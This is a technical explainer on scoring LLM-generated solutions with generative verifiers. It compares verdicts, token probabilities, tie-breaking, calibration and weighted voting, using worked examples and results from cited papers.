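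The same verifier, trained only on grade-school problems, raised accuracy on the competition problems of MATH500 from 28% to 44.6% with 32 candidates, also beating self-consistency. It matched the classifier's best-of-32 accuracy with about 5 candidates, 6.4 times fewer. But it wrote 32 rationales for each candidate, so it did not necessarily use less computation in total.

The margin over the classifier was smaller on the mathematics subjects of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice tests. Both verifiers had trained only on grade-school problems. Accuracy is in per cent.

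| MMLU subject | One sample | Classifier, best-of-N | GenRM, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

GenRM's lead grows with difficulty, but the last two subjects have only about 100 questions each, so it amounts to three or four questions.

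The largest gain was on two tasks, sorting words alphabetically and joining their last letters. Average accuracy rose from 5% to 45.3%, nearly as high as with an oracle. The verifier was trained on lists of two to four words and tested on lists of five or six. A program wrote the training rationales for these tasks, so they contained no errors. The result is close to a best case for the method, since few real tasks have a program that can write perfect rationales.

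One baseline had a judge write 32 rationales on each candidate and took the majority verdict. GenRM did better, but the judge was Gemini 1.0 Pro, prompted but not trained as a verifier, while GenRM was a trained Gemma model. Because the model and training differed as well as the scoring rule, the comparison can't show how much the scoring rule contributed. Isolating its effect would require scoring the same trained verifier's rationales both by majority verdict and by the probability of "correct". There was also no test of filtering the candidates by verdict and then voting among those left.

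### Finding the right token

Most of the practical difficulties are in step 3. In many vocabularies, "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front are three different tokens. Suppose a verifier gives 0.70 to the version with the space, 0.05 to each of the other two and 0.20 to "No". A program that reads only the plain "Yes" will record 0.05, which becomes 0.20 when divided by the sum for "Yes" and "No". Adding up all the variants gives 0.80. Having the verifier write out a few verdicts first will show which tokens it uses.

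Published formulas don't always give the exact token. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines its score as the probability of "True", but its prompts tell the verifier to answer with a lower-case "true". A longer word such as "incorrect" may also take two tokens, in which case the probability of its first token is the one to compare with that of "correct".

When Khalifa and colleagues prompted reasoning models to check solutions without training them for it, many outputs contained no usable verdict. Some models started solving the problem from scratch, while others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. For a 14-billion-parameter model, accurate checks were typically shorter than 3,000 tokens, and inaccurate ones often ran to 7,000 or 8,000. Fine-tuning on just 1,000 good rationales greatly reduced these failures for most models, though not for QwQ-32B-Preview.

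Their remedy at the scoring stage is to force a verdict. The verifier writes up to 8,192 tokens, then the program adds the text "Is the solution correct?" and divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Every candidate then gets a score, but the score can be misleading. If "yes" has a probability of 0.002 and "no" has 0.001, the score is 0.67, although the model was almost certainly about to write something else. Recording the combined probability along with the score makes such cases easy to spot.

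### The effect of temperature

The K rationales need a positive temperature, because at zero they would all be identical. Temperature also affects the verdict's probability, and inference software differs in whether it reports probabilities before or after applying temperature.

With one rationale per candidate, this second effect doesn't change the ranking if the score is the ratio from step 4, because lowering the temperature pushes every score away from 0.5 but keeps the order. With several rationales, the effect can change the winner. Suppose candidate A has logit differences of 4 and −1 after its two rationales, and candidate B has 0.4 after both. At a temperature of 1, A has the higher average score, 0.63 against 0.60, but at 0.5, B does, 0.69 against 0.56. As the temperature approaches zero, each probability approaches 0 or 1, and the average approaches the fraction of "correct" verdicts.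 Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same temperature.

### Interfaces that hide the probabilities

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the commercial models whose public interfaces return only text. Support for log probabilities can also differ between models from one company. Kwok and colleagues obtained the 20 most likely tokens at each position from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in the Google forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level* got an error message that Gemini 2.0 Flash did not support log probabilities.

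OpenAI's error message for some models reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". But users in a thread on the company's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, obtained log probabilities from several GPT-5 models, including with the reasoning effort set to "none". A reasoned verdict is still possible at that setting, because users can prompt for a rationale in the visible answer. For some models, the request worked for the chosen token but failed when users asked for two or more alternatives. According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support the "none" setting but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so this method presumably doesn't work for the latter two.

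Another user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the list of log probabilities was empty whenever the request required a fixed JSON format. Asking for the verdict as plain text avoids this.

Which workaround is best depends on what the service returns:

- If it returns only the most likely tokens and "Yes" is missing, its probability is at most that of the least likely token listed. With 20 alternatives this is below 0.05, and usually far below, so treating it as zero does little harm.
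- If it returns only the probability of the token it chose, that is enough for a ranking. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026), which selects among generated images, uses the probability itself when the verdict is "yes" and its negative when the verdict is "no". A confident "yes" then ranks highest and a confident "no" lowest.
- If it returns only text, the verifier can judge each candidate several times, and the verdict fraction replaces the probability score.

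Kwok and colleagues tried a fourth option, which uses two models. GPT-5.5 wrote an analysis of two attempts at a command-line task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash read the attempts and the analysis and supplied the probabilities. With one evaluation per pair, this combination identified the successful attempt 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.7% for Gemini alone and 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own scores from 1 to 10, which tied in 10.9% of cases. With 16 evaluations, the combination reached 81.2% and GPT-5.5's scores reached 79.1%. The combination helps, but its probabilities come from Gemini and don't measure GPT-5.5's confidence.

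### How later verifiers read the score

*ScalePRM* (2025) still uses GenRM's question for one of its verifiers, which gives only a final verdict. Its two other formats label each step of the solution before ending in a final "Yes" or "No", and one of them also gives a rationale before each label.

Some verifiers compute a solution's score from a probability for each step. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the probabilities of a special token meaning "no error" after every step. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) also uses a product, in which each factor is the probability that a step is correct if all the earlier ones were, so the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct.

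Multiplying the step probabilities favours short solutions over equally sound longer ones. If a verifier gives 0.98 to every sound step, a ten-step solution scores 0.82 and a thirty-step solution scores 0.55. Khalifa and colleagues avoid this by asking one question about the whole solution after the verifier has labelled the steps. However, they report that once their verifier has marked one step as incorrect, it becomes more likely to mark the following steps as incorrect too.

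Kwok and colleagues replaced the two answer words with a scale of 20 levels. The score is the expected level,

$$\sum_{g=1}^{20} p_\theta(v_g)\,\phi(v_g),$$

where $v_g$ is the token for level $g$ and $\phi(v_g)$ is its value. With only two levels, worth 1 and 0, this would be GenRM's probability of "Yes". The levels are letters because a number such as 17 may take two tokens, and then no single position would contain the whole distribution.

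The finer scale is meant to help when the probability of "True" saturates. Kwok and colleagues describe a robotics verifier whose probability reached 1.0 almost as soon as the robot began, so the score could not reflect the robot's later failure. On pairs of command-line attempts, accuracy rose from 73.1% with the coarsest scale to 77.5% with 20 levels. Averaging over three criteria, such as whether the output had the right format, gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for each criterion alone.

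This verifier takes two candidates as input, so a candidate's score depends on the other one in the prompt. *GenSelect* (2025) points out that it isn't obvious how to use such a verifier for best-of-N. Kwok and colleagues run a tournament that compares every candidate with a few early leaders and selects the candidate with the best average result.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues kept the two answer words and changed the checking that precedes them. Their verifier plans its checks, works through them over several turns and can run Python code up to three times. It makes one pass forward from the problem to the answer and another backward from the answer to the problem. The score is the average probability of "True" over the two passes, and the verifier can repeat the passes and average again.

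The verifier's training differs from GenRM's in a way that affects the score. After fine-tuning on 15,000 filtered examples, the verifier was trained with reinforcement learning on another 50,000, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. If a share $q$ of similar solutions are correct and the verifier outputs "True" with probability $p$, the chance of a right verdict is $qp+(1-q)(1-p)$. This is linear in $p$, so when $q$ exceeds one half, the expected reward is highest at $p=1$. GenRM's loss is lowest at $p=q$, whereas this reward pushes $p$ towards 0 or 1, so most of the gradation in candidates' scores has to come from the averaging.

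The method still selected well. With 128 candidates per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 4-billion-parameter verifier reached 79.0% on MATH500. Its base model, used as a judge without verifier training, reached 72.4%, and a 70-billion-parameter classifier reached 55.4%. The verifier still scored 77.4% without Python, so the code contributed little of the gain. On AIME 2024, the verifier solved 16 of the 30 problems and the base model solved 11. Zhang, Fu and colleagues compared their verifier with fifteen others but not with majority voting, so these results don't show how much ranking improves on voting.

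## What the probability tells you that the verdict does not

A fair comparison of the verdict and the probability uses the same candidates, verifier and rationales, and changes only how a program reads the verifier's conclusion.

In the simplest case, the verifier writes one rationale per candidate and its verdict is always the more probable word. The probability of "Yes" is then above 0.5 for every candidate that passes and below 0.5 for every candidate that fails. Ranking by this probability therefore keeps every passing candidate above every failing one, and can only add an order among candidates with the same verdict.

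The verifier in the filtering example passed correct candidates at a rate of 0.8 and wrong ones at 0.3. If it checks one correct and one wrong candidate independently, only the correct one passes 56% of the time, only the wrong one passes 6% of the time, and the verdicts tie 38% of the time. Choosing at random between tied candidates gives an accuracy of 75%. If the probabilities put 70% of the tied pairs in the right order, accuracy rises to about 83%. With $r$ for the share of tied pairs and $a$ for the accuracy of the probabilities on those pairs, the gain is

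$$r\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The probability adds nothing if there are no ties, or if it orders tied pairs no better than chance.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, call the verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the probability. They evaluate scores by AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, counting a tie as half. The 75% in the example is the verdict's AUROC.

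### Ties between ratings

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had judges rate responses from 1 to 9 and compared the most probable rating (the mode) with the average of all nine ratings weighted by their probabilities (the mean). For a yes-or-no question, the mode would be the verdict and the mean would be the probability of "Yes".

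The task was to predict which of two responses people preferred. A tie counted as half a correct prediction, the average score from breaking ties at random. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. These covered four judge models and several prompt formats, with and without a rationale.

The next table shows the judges' accuracy and tie rates, in per cent, when they rated one response at a time without a rationale. The responses came from RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs.

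| Judge | Accuracy of the mode | Accuracy of the mean | Pairs with tied modes | Accuracy of the mean on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 17 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 35 | 69 |

By the formula above, breaking the ties should add 3.7 points for GPT-4o and about 6.7 for Llama. The actual gains were 4.0 and 7.1, so ties account for almost all of the difference.

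A finer scale doesn't make the mode as accurate as the mean. With 99 levels instead of 9, GPT-4o's modes tied on 20% of pairs and their accuracy fell to 81.7%. When the mean was rounded to the nearest of the 99 levels, only 3% of pairs tied and accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 86.7% without rounding. Keeping only the most probable rating loses the information, while rounding does little harm if the scale is fine enough.

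Verdicts also lose information when a program combines two judgements. A judge that chooses between two responses tends to favour one position in the prompt, so researchers usually run it in both orders. Wang and colleagues had Llama write a rationale and then answer "better", "equal" or "worse". Taking a verdict from each order and combining them gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench. Averaging the probabilities before taking a verdict gave 73.1%. If the two orders produce opposite verdicts, the verdicts cancel out, but the averaged probabilities still show which preference was stronger.

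### The results of LLM-as-a-Verifier

Kwok and colleagues made a similar comparison on long attempts at command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench V2. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored pairs of attempts, one successful and one failed. The discrete judge took the most probable score, while the continuous verifier took the expected score over a 20-level scale, using the formula in the previous section.

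The continuous score was higher for the successful attempt in 74.7% of pairs with one evaluation per pair, and in 77.5% with sixteen evaluations averaged. The discrete judge tied on 26.7% of pairs with one evaluation and on 5.5% with sixteen, while the continuous scores never tied. Kwok and colleagues report that a single continuous evaluation was as accurate as the discrete judge with sixteen.

But this accuracy counts a tie as a failure, because the successful attempt must score strictly higher. A system that chose between tied attempts at random would be right half the time. If the discrete judge was about 74.7% accurate with sixteen evaluations, breaking its remaining ties this way would add 2.75 points and bring it to about 77.5%, level with the continuous score. The probabilities can help more with a single evaluation, when more than a quarter of the pairs are tied.

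Random tie-breaking also changes the result of the two-model experiment from the previous section, in which GPT-5.5 wrote the analysis and Gemini supplied the probabilities. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The fourth column adds half the tie rate to the accuracy of GPT-5.5's own scores.

| Evaluations | GPT-5.5's scores | Ties | GPT-5.5's scores, ties broken at random | GPT-5.5's analysis, Gemini's probabilities |
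|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 10.9 | 80.4 | 80.1 |
| 4 | 77.6 | 7.0 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| 16 | 79.1 | 5.0 | 81.6 | 81.2 |

The apparent advantage of combining GPT-5.5's scores with a second model's probabilities disappears. When GPT-5.5 gave both attempts the same score, using those probabilities to choose between them was no better than flipping a coin.

One of the paper's examples gives the full count of ties and errors. The task was to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. The successful attempt waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The failed attempt compared its query with the original only on a modified copy of the database. Gemini's analysis found this flaw but described it as if the difference were marginal. Kwok and colleagues ran the comparison 100 times, and the last two columns are calculated from their counts.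 The final column is the chance that the successful attempt wins more of 16 independent runs, with random tie-breaking.

| Score | Right | Tied | Wrong | Expected right with random tie-breaking | Chance of being right after 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable of 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56 | 94% |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69 | 94% |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77 | 99% |

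If we count only the runs that were right, the continuous scores look about six times as good as the discrete judge. With ties broken at random, their advantage in a single run is 13 or 21 points. The continuous scores were also higher for the failed attempt in 31 and 23 runs, which never happened with the discrete judge. A system that can rerun the judge after a tie might therefore do better with the discrete scores on this pair, since they were right whenever they differed between the two attempts. The pair was chosen to illustrate the benefit of continuous scores, so the size of the advantage may not be typical.

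The difference was larger on robot videos. With Qwen3.6, the discrete judge picked the video with more progress in 70.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 87.4% for the continuous score with eight evaluations. Breaking ties at random could close that gap only if about a third of the discrete judge's comparisons were ties.

A finer scale may help less than the 4.4-point gain in the previous section suggests. On the command-line pairs, the average score gap between successful and failed attempts, divided by its standard deviation, rose only from 0.775 with the coarsest scale to 0.799 with 20 levels. If the gaps were normally distributed, that would improve accuracy by 0.7 points. In tests by Wang and colleagues, going from 9 levels to 99 lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o's mean rating by 1.3 points and left Llama's unchanged.

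Kwok and colleagues also used the continuous scores for best-of-N selection, with the tournament described earlier. From five GPT-5.5 attempts per Terminal-Bench task, the tournament selected a successful one 86.5% of the time. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time and a perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, so the tournament achieved 38% of the possible gain. The improvement over a single attempt is about three of the benchmark's 89 tasks.

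On SWE-bench Verified, the three candidates came from three different models and had an average accuracy of 76.1%. Selection reached 78.2%, and oracle accuracy was 84.4%. Always using the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, would have given 76.8%, 1.4 points less than selection. On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in simulated health records, selection from five attempts raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73.3%.

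The results on these three benchmarks don't show how much of the gain came from the probabilities, because no discrete judge selected from the same candidates. The method reached 90.0% on AIME problems, compared with 83.3% for an ordinary judge. But the ordinary judge scored one candidate at a time, and an earlier method that compared pairs had reached 86.0%.

### How a rationale removes the uncertainty

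A verifier's probability is most useful when it varies, and writing a rationale first tends to make it vary less. If the rationale concludes that the total should be 20 instead of 12, the verdict that follows is hardly in doubt. The same verifier might have written another rationale that missed the mistake, but the probability after the first rationale doesn't reflect that possibility.

Wang and colleagues measured how widely each judge's probability was spread over a rating scale converted to run from 0 to 1. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o, and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama, when the judge gave a rationale.

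Accuracy also often fell when the judge gave a rationale. With the mean as the score, judging without a rationale was more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. On RewardBench, Llama's accuracy using the mean was 79.3% without a rationale and 72.7% with one. Its accuracy using the mode fell less, from 72.2% to 69.6%, which would be expected if the rationale removes information that the mode ignores. GPT-4o's accuracy using the mean fell by only 0.6 points.

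These results seem to contradict the GenRM experiments, where rationales produced the large gains. The task may partly explain the difference, since people's preferences between two responses are often less clear-cut than the answer to a mathematics problem. But Llama also did better without a rationale on RewardBench's reasoning questions (81.9% compared with 70.2%). The number and quality of the rationales probably matter more. GenRM was trained to check solutions and averaged its scores over 32 rationales, while these judges wrote one brief explanation each, mostly without special training.

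Rationales also helped smaller judges when they had to choose between two responses instead of rating them. In the most extreme case, removing the rationale lowered the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained as a judge, from 75.4% to 33.4%. So the results are a reason to avoid relying on a single short rationale, but not a reason to omit rationales when checking mathematics.

Averaging over several rationales recovers the missing uncertainty. Suppose a verifier writes four rationales about one candidate and the probabilities of "Yes" are 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.02. Each rationale leaves almost no doubt, but their average, $\bar p$, is 0.74. For a verdict sampled after one of these rationales, the variance is the sum of two parts:

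$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The first part is the uncertainty left after each rationale, and the second comes from differences between rationales. In the example, the total is 0.192, with 0.020 in the first part and 0.173 in the second. About 90% of the uncertainty therefore can't be measured from any single probability.

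*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* uses this idea to estimate how uncertain a verifier is about a solution step. It averages the probability of an error over several sampled rationales and computes the entropy of the result. With two possible outcomes, entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when they are equally likely. The average of the four probabilities above has an entropy of 0.83 bits, compared with 0.14 bits for each probability alone.

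### When counting verdicts is enough

The verdict fraction almost equals the probability score when each probability is close to 0 or 1. In the example with four rationales, the fraction is 0.75 and the score is 0.74.

Counting "Yes" verdicts takes more rationales than averaging their probabilities to reach the same precision. Both methods approach the same value as more rationales are sampled, but the fraction of "Yes" verdicts has extra noise from sampling each verdict. By the variance formula, its variance is larger by a factor equal to the total variance divided by the variance between rationales. In the example, this factor is 1.11, so counting needs about 11% more rationales.

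Counting verdicts takes many more rationales when the rationales leave real doubt. If the four probabilities were 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, the total variance would be 0.24 and the variance between rationales only 0.005. Counting would then need 48 times as many rationales as averaging the probabilities to reach the same precision.

This makes it plausible that counting verdicts "also works well", as Singhi and colleagues remark in a footnote. Their fine-tuned verifiers wrote rationales of up to 2,048 tokens, often longer than the solution itself, and they sampled up to 32 rationales for each candidate. Under those conditions, most of the uncertainty probably comes from differences between rationales. The footnote gives no accuracy figures, so counting may still lose a little accuracy.

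Counting "correct" verdicts still produces ties. One verdict per candidate allows two possible scores and 32 allow 33, while Singhi and colleagues ranked up to 256 candidates per problem. A tie for the highest score does no harm if all the tied candidates are correct, but it matters if only some are, which is more likely with just one or two verdicts per candidate.

After reasoning, some models spread probability more evenly across the possible answers than others. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities that models gave to the options of multiple-choice questions. The gpt-oss and Magistral models settled on one option early in their reasoning and ended with nearly all the probability on it, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 discussed several options and kept the probability more evenly spread. The difference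 was more closely associated with the company that made the model than with the model's size, which suggests that training is responsible, although the study could not test this. These models were answering questions, not checking solutions, so a user would still need to measure the spread for a particular verifier.

Averaging can't recover a doubt that never affects the conclusion. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied judges that could label the evidence for a claim as conflicting. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence generally refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

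In a separate test, Xu asked individual judges in a fresh context whether the evidence was two-sided. Two judges said it was in about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly chosen a side, but in less than 12% of those where choosing a side was right. Asking separately about a known weakness can therefore reveal a doubt that neither the verdict nor the confidence shows.

### Order and calibration

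A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers, so that 80% of the candidates with a score of 0.8 are correct. Ranking by probability doesn't require calibration. Gulati and Wunder point out that any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order, such as squaring every score, leads to the same selection.

Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking, or the reverse. If 70% of all candidates are correct and a verifier gives every one a score of 0.7, its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among them. If it instead gives 0.02 to every correct candidate and 0.01 to every wrong one, its scores are badly calibrated, but ranking by them always selects a correct candidate when there is one, whereas filtering by verdict would reject every candidate.

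A change in the proportion of correct candidates can also make a threshold unreliable without affecting the ranking. Suppose a verifier trained on equal numbers of correct and wrong candidates gives a candidate a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If only a tenth of the candidates for the current problem are correct, those odds should be divided by nine, which gives a probability of about 0.31. This correction would move the candidate below a threshold of 0.5, but it divides the odds of every candidate for the problem by nine, so their order stays the same.

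*In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) used Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, to judge whether factual statements generated by a language model were correct. Flan-T5-XXL rejected many true statements, but among the rejected statements of the same kind, the true ones had higher probabilities of "yes" than the false ones. The paper therefore filtered statements by this probability, with a separate threshold for each kind. Each threshold started at 0.85 and was lowered in steps of 0.05 until some statements passed.

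Filter-then-vote could also use the probability. A verdict fixes the threshold at 0.5, but with the probability, a user can choose a lower threshold for a strict verifier or a higher one for a lenient verifier, ideally by testing thresholds on labelled problems similar to the real ones.

The rule that only order matters holds only if the transformation comes after any averaging over rationales. Applying it to each probability beforehand can change the winner, as the temperature example in the previous section showed. The rule also applies only to selecting the top candidate. A weighted vote adds up the scores of different candidates, so their sizes matter too.

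Müller and colleagues asked models to classify their own answers as true or false and used the probability of "true" as a confidence score. Many models gave probabilities close to 1 for nearly every answer, and the scores had no meaningful relation to accuracy. Recalibration would not make these scores better at ranking answers, because the usual methods stretch or shift the scores but keep their order.

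However, the comparison grouped answers with similar scores, so it could have missed a useful difference between 0.9990 and 0.9999. Software may also round both to 1. Recording the probability of "No" and choosing the candidate with the lowest value helps avoid this rounding, because 0.0010 and 0.0001 remain distinct.

Müller and colleagues generated ten responses per prompt and found that the share reaching the same conclusion was a much better guide to accuracy. This share was well calibrated across the models and datasets, although it fails when a model repeats the same mistake. Voting uses this information, which ranking by the verifier's probability leaves out.

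### Scores that contain little information

Breaking ties doesn't help if the verifier can't tell the tied candidates apart. *Nika at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (Baxevanakis and Yang, 2026) tested small vision-language models on 4,651 exam questions presented as images. The model that wrote the candidates also rated them from 1 to 5 on three criteria, and each candidate's score was the average of its three ratings. Only 13 scores were possible, and 40% of candidates received the same one, an average of 4 out of 5. On 59% of the questions, several candidates tied for the highest score.

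The critic rated candidates without using token probabilities. The rest of the data suggests that replacing its ratings with expected values would gain little. Correct candidates scored 0.713 on average and wrong ones 0.687. Candidates with a perfect score were correct only about 40% of the time, compared with 34% for the most common score. In the formula at the start of this section, $r$ is large but $a$ is probably close to one half.

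The critic's prompt may have contributed to the problem, because it asked for the score before the reason.

Baxevanakis and Yang used the critic only on questions where no answer had at least five of the eight votes. With candidates from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its overall accuracy equaled that of majority voting. With candidates from the stronger Qwen3.5-4B, it corrected 37 wrong majority answers but overturned 59 right ones.

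A separately trained verifier that gave finely graded scores improved accuracy by 0.45 points on the weaker model's candidates, which was not statistically significant, and lowered it by 0.09 points on the stronger model's. Its top candidate led the runner-up by an average of 0.049 when it corrected a wrong majority answer and 0.048 when it replaced a correct one with a wrong one. The size of the lead therefore did not indicate whether to trust the verifier over the majority.

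Even an informative probability may not reflect everything the verifier has computed. Gulati and Wunder trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the internal activations of three open models just before the verdict. They used the probe's score or the probability of "Yes" to select the 5% of answers most in need of review. In all six combinations of model and dataset, selecting by the probe's score found more of the errors, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points, with a median of 7.4.

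The probe needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, and it became less accurate when trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, or the reverse. The experiment tested how well the probe selects answers to review across many questions, and a probe that does this well may be less useful for choosing among several answers to the same question.

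## Weighted voting, and two sets of candidates scored by each rule

Probability ranking ignores how many candidates agree on an answer, and filter-then-vote ignores how narrowly each candidate passed or failed. A weighted vote uses both pieces of information. Each candidate votes for its final answer with a weight that depends on its score, and the answer with the largest total wins. With $a_i$ for the final answer of candidate $i$, $s_i$ for its score and $w$ for the function that turns scores into weights, the rule returns

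$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} w(s_i).$$

In the basic version the weight is the score itself, $w(s)=s$.

The rule dates from 2022, the same year as self-consistency, when Li, Lin and colleagues called it a "voting verifier" in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*. Their verifier was a small classifier that estimated the probability that a solution led to the right answer. They sampled 100 solutions per question from three OpenAI models of the time. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent.

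| Generator | Plain vote | Verifier alone | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 21.3 | 27.0 | 30.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 61.3 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | 80.0 | 65.9 | 82.3 |

With code-davinci-002, choosing the answer by verifier score alone was 14.1 points less accurate than a plain vote, but weighting the votes by the same scores was 2.3 points more accurate. So scores that are too unreliable to choose an answer alone can still improve a vote. On CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships, the plain vote was right 43.8% of the time, while the verifier alone and the weighted vote were each right 95.9% of the time. The verifier was so accurate there that combining its scores with votes didn't improve the result.

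### The other rules as special cases

Different choices of $w$ reproduce the rules in the earlier sections.

- If $w$ is 1 for a candidate that passes and 0 for one that fails, the result is filter-then-vote.
- If $w$ is the same for every candidate, the result is self-consistency.
- If $w(s)=s^\alpha$, the exponent $\alpha$ moves the rule between voting and ranking. At $\alpha=0$ it is a plain vote, at $\alpha=1$ the basic weighted vote, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches picking the top candidate. At $\alpha=20$, a candidate with a score of 0.97 outweighs 47 candidates with scores of 0.80.

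Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, instead use $w(s)=e^{s/T}$ and tune the temperature $T$ on held-out questions. As $T$ goes from very low to very high, the rule shifts from choosing the top-scoring candidate to taking a plain vote.

Another way to move between voting and probability ranking is to limit how many candidates count toward each answer. In the GenRM experiments, Zhang and colleagues added up only the highest few scores for each answer, four on MATH and six on GSM8K, which worked slightly better than adding up all of them. Counting only the highest score for each answer would be the same as probability ranking.

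When two candidates disagree, a weighted vote always picks the same answer as probability ranking, while a plain vote ties. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), a compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using two samples scored 72.7% on MATH500 with a weighted vote and 70.0% with a plain vote. It scored 71.0% with a single greedy answer.

### Two sets of eight candidates

The following two sets are invented. The correct answer is A in both.

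- **Set one:** three candidates answer A, with scores of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. Four answer B, with 0.55, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. One answers C, with 0.97.
- **Set two:** one candidate answers A, with a score of 0.90. Four answer B, with 0.60, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.55. Three give unrelated answers, with 0.10 each.

| Rule | Set one: A, B, C | Returns | Set two: A, B, each other answer | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
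| Plain vote | 3, 4, 1 | B | 1, 4, 1 | B |
| Filter at 0.5, then vote | 3, 1, 1 | **A** | 1, 4, 0 | B |
| Weighted vote | 2.10, 1.45, 0.97 | **A** | 0.90, 2.30, 0.10 | B |
| Highest score | 0.80, 0.55, 0.97 | C | 0.90, 0.60, 0.10 | **A** |

In set one, the verifier gives most of the candidates with the wrong answer B a low probability of being correct, so both the filter and the weights remove B's lead. C is a single wrong solution that looks convincing, so ranking returns it. In a vote, the three decent solutions together outweigh it.

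In set two, the verifier narrowly passes all four candidates for B, which share a mistake. The filter counts a score of 0.55 the same as one of 0.90. The weighted vote gives the higher score more weight, but not enough for A to win. The correct answer wins under the same condition as in filtering, with average scores in place of pass rates. B has four times as many votes as A, while A's score is only about 1.6 times B's average. Scores between 0.5 and 1 differ by at most a factor of two, so when all candidates pass, a basic weighted vote cannot overturn a lead of two to one or more.

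The filter and the basic weighted vote agree on both sets, but they can disagree. If three correct candidates score 0.45 each and one wrong candidate scores 0.55, the filter keeps only the wrong one, while the weighted vote favours the correct answer by 1.35 to 0.55. The weighted vote does worse when five wrong candidates share an answer and score 0.20 each, because their total of 1.00 beats a single correct candidate with 0.97, whereas the filter discards all five and keeps the correct one.

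In set one, the vote returns B when the exponent $\alpha$ is below about 0.4, A from there to about 3.5, and C above that. In set two, it switches from B to A when $\alpha$ rises above about 3.1. An exponent of 3.3 would therefore get both sets right, but finding that value requires knowing the answers, so in practice the exponent has to be chosen using labelled problems. The best value for one verifier may not suit another.

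### Reading the totals as probabilities

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* gives the basic weighted vote a probabilistic meaning. Write $P(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the generator produces solution $y$ to problem $x$, and $V(y\mid x)$ for the verifier's score. If the verifier is calibrated, $V$ is the probability that the solution is correct, so

$$P(y\mid x)\,V(y\mid x) = \Pr(y \text{ and correct}\mid x).$$

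Dividing by the sum of this product over all possible solutions gives $\Pr(y\mid x,\text{correct})$, the distribution of the generator's solutions given that they are correct. No one can compute that sum directly. But the candidates are already samples from $P$, so weighting each one by its score gives an estimate, a technique called importance sampling. For a final answer $a$,

$$\Pr(a\mid x,\text{correct}) \approx \frac{\sum_{i:\,a_i=a} s_i}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

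In set one the scores add up to 4.52, so A gets 46%, B 32% and C 21%. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) uses shares like these as a baseline score for each answer. The answer with the largest share also wins the weighted vote, because each answer's total is divided by the same number.

Suppose filtering uses one sampled verdict per candidate, and the verifier outputs "Yes" for candidate $i$ with probability $s_i$. The expected number of an answer's candidates that pass the filter is then the sum of those candidates' scores. Weighted voting compares these expected numbers directly, which avoids the randomness of a single set of verdicts.

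The shares in set one are not the probabilities that each answer is right. Only one answer can be right, so the probabilities for different answers can't add up to more than 1, yet one candidate for A scores 0.80 and the candidate for C scores 0.97. Each score may be calibrated on average over many problems, but the verifier scored each candidate separately. A high-scoring candidate for A should lower confidence in C, and the formula doesn't correct for this.

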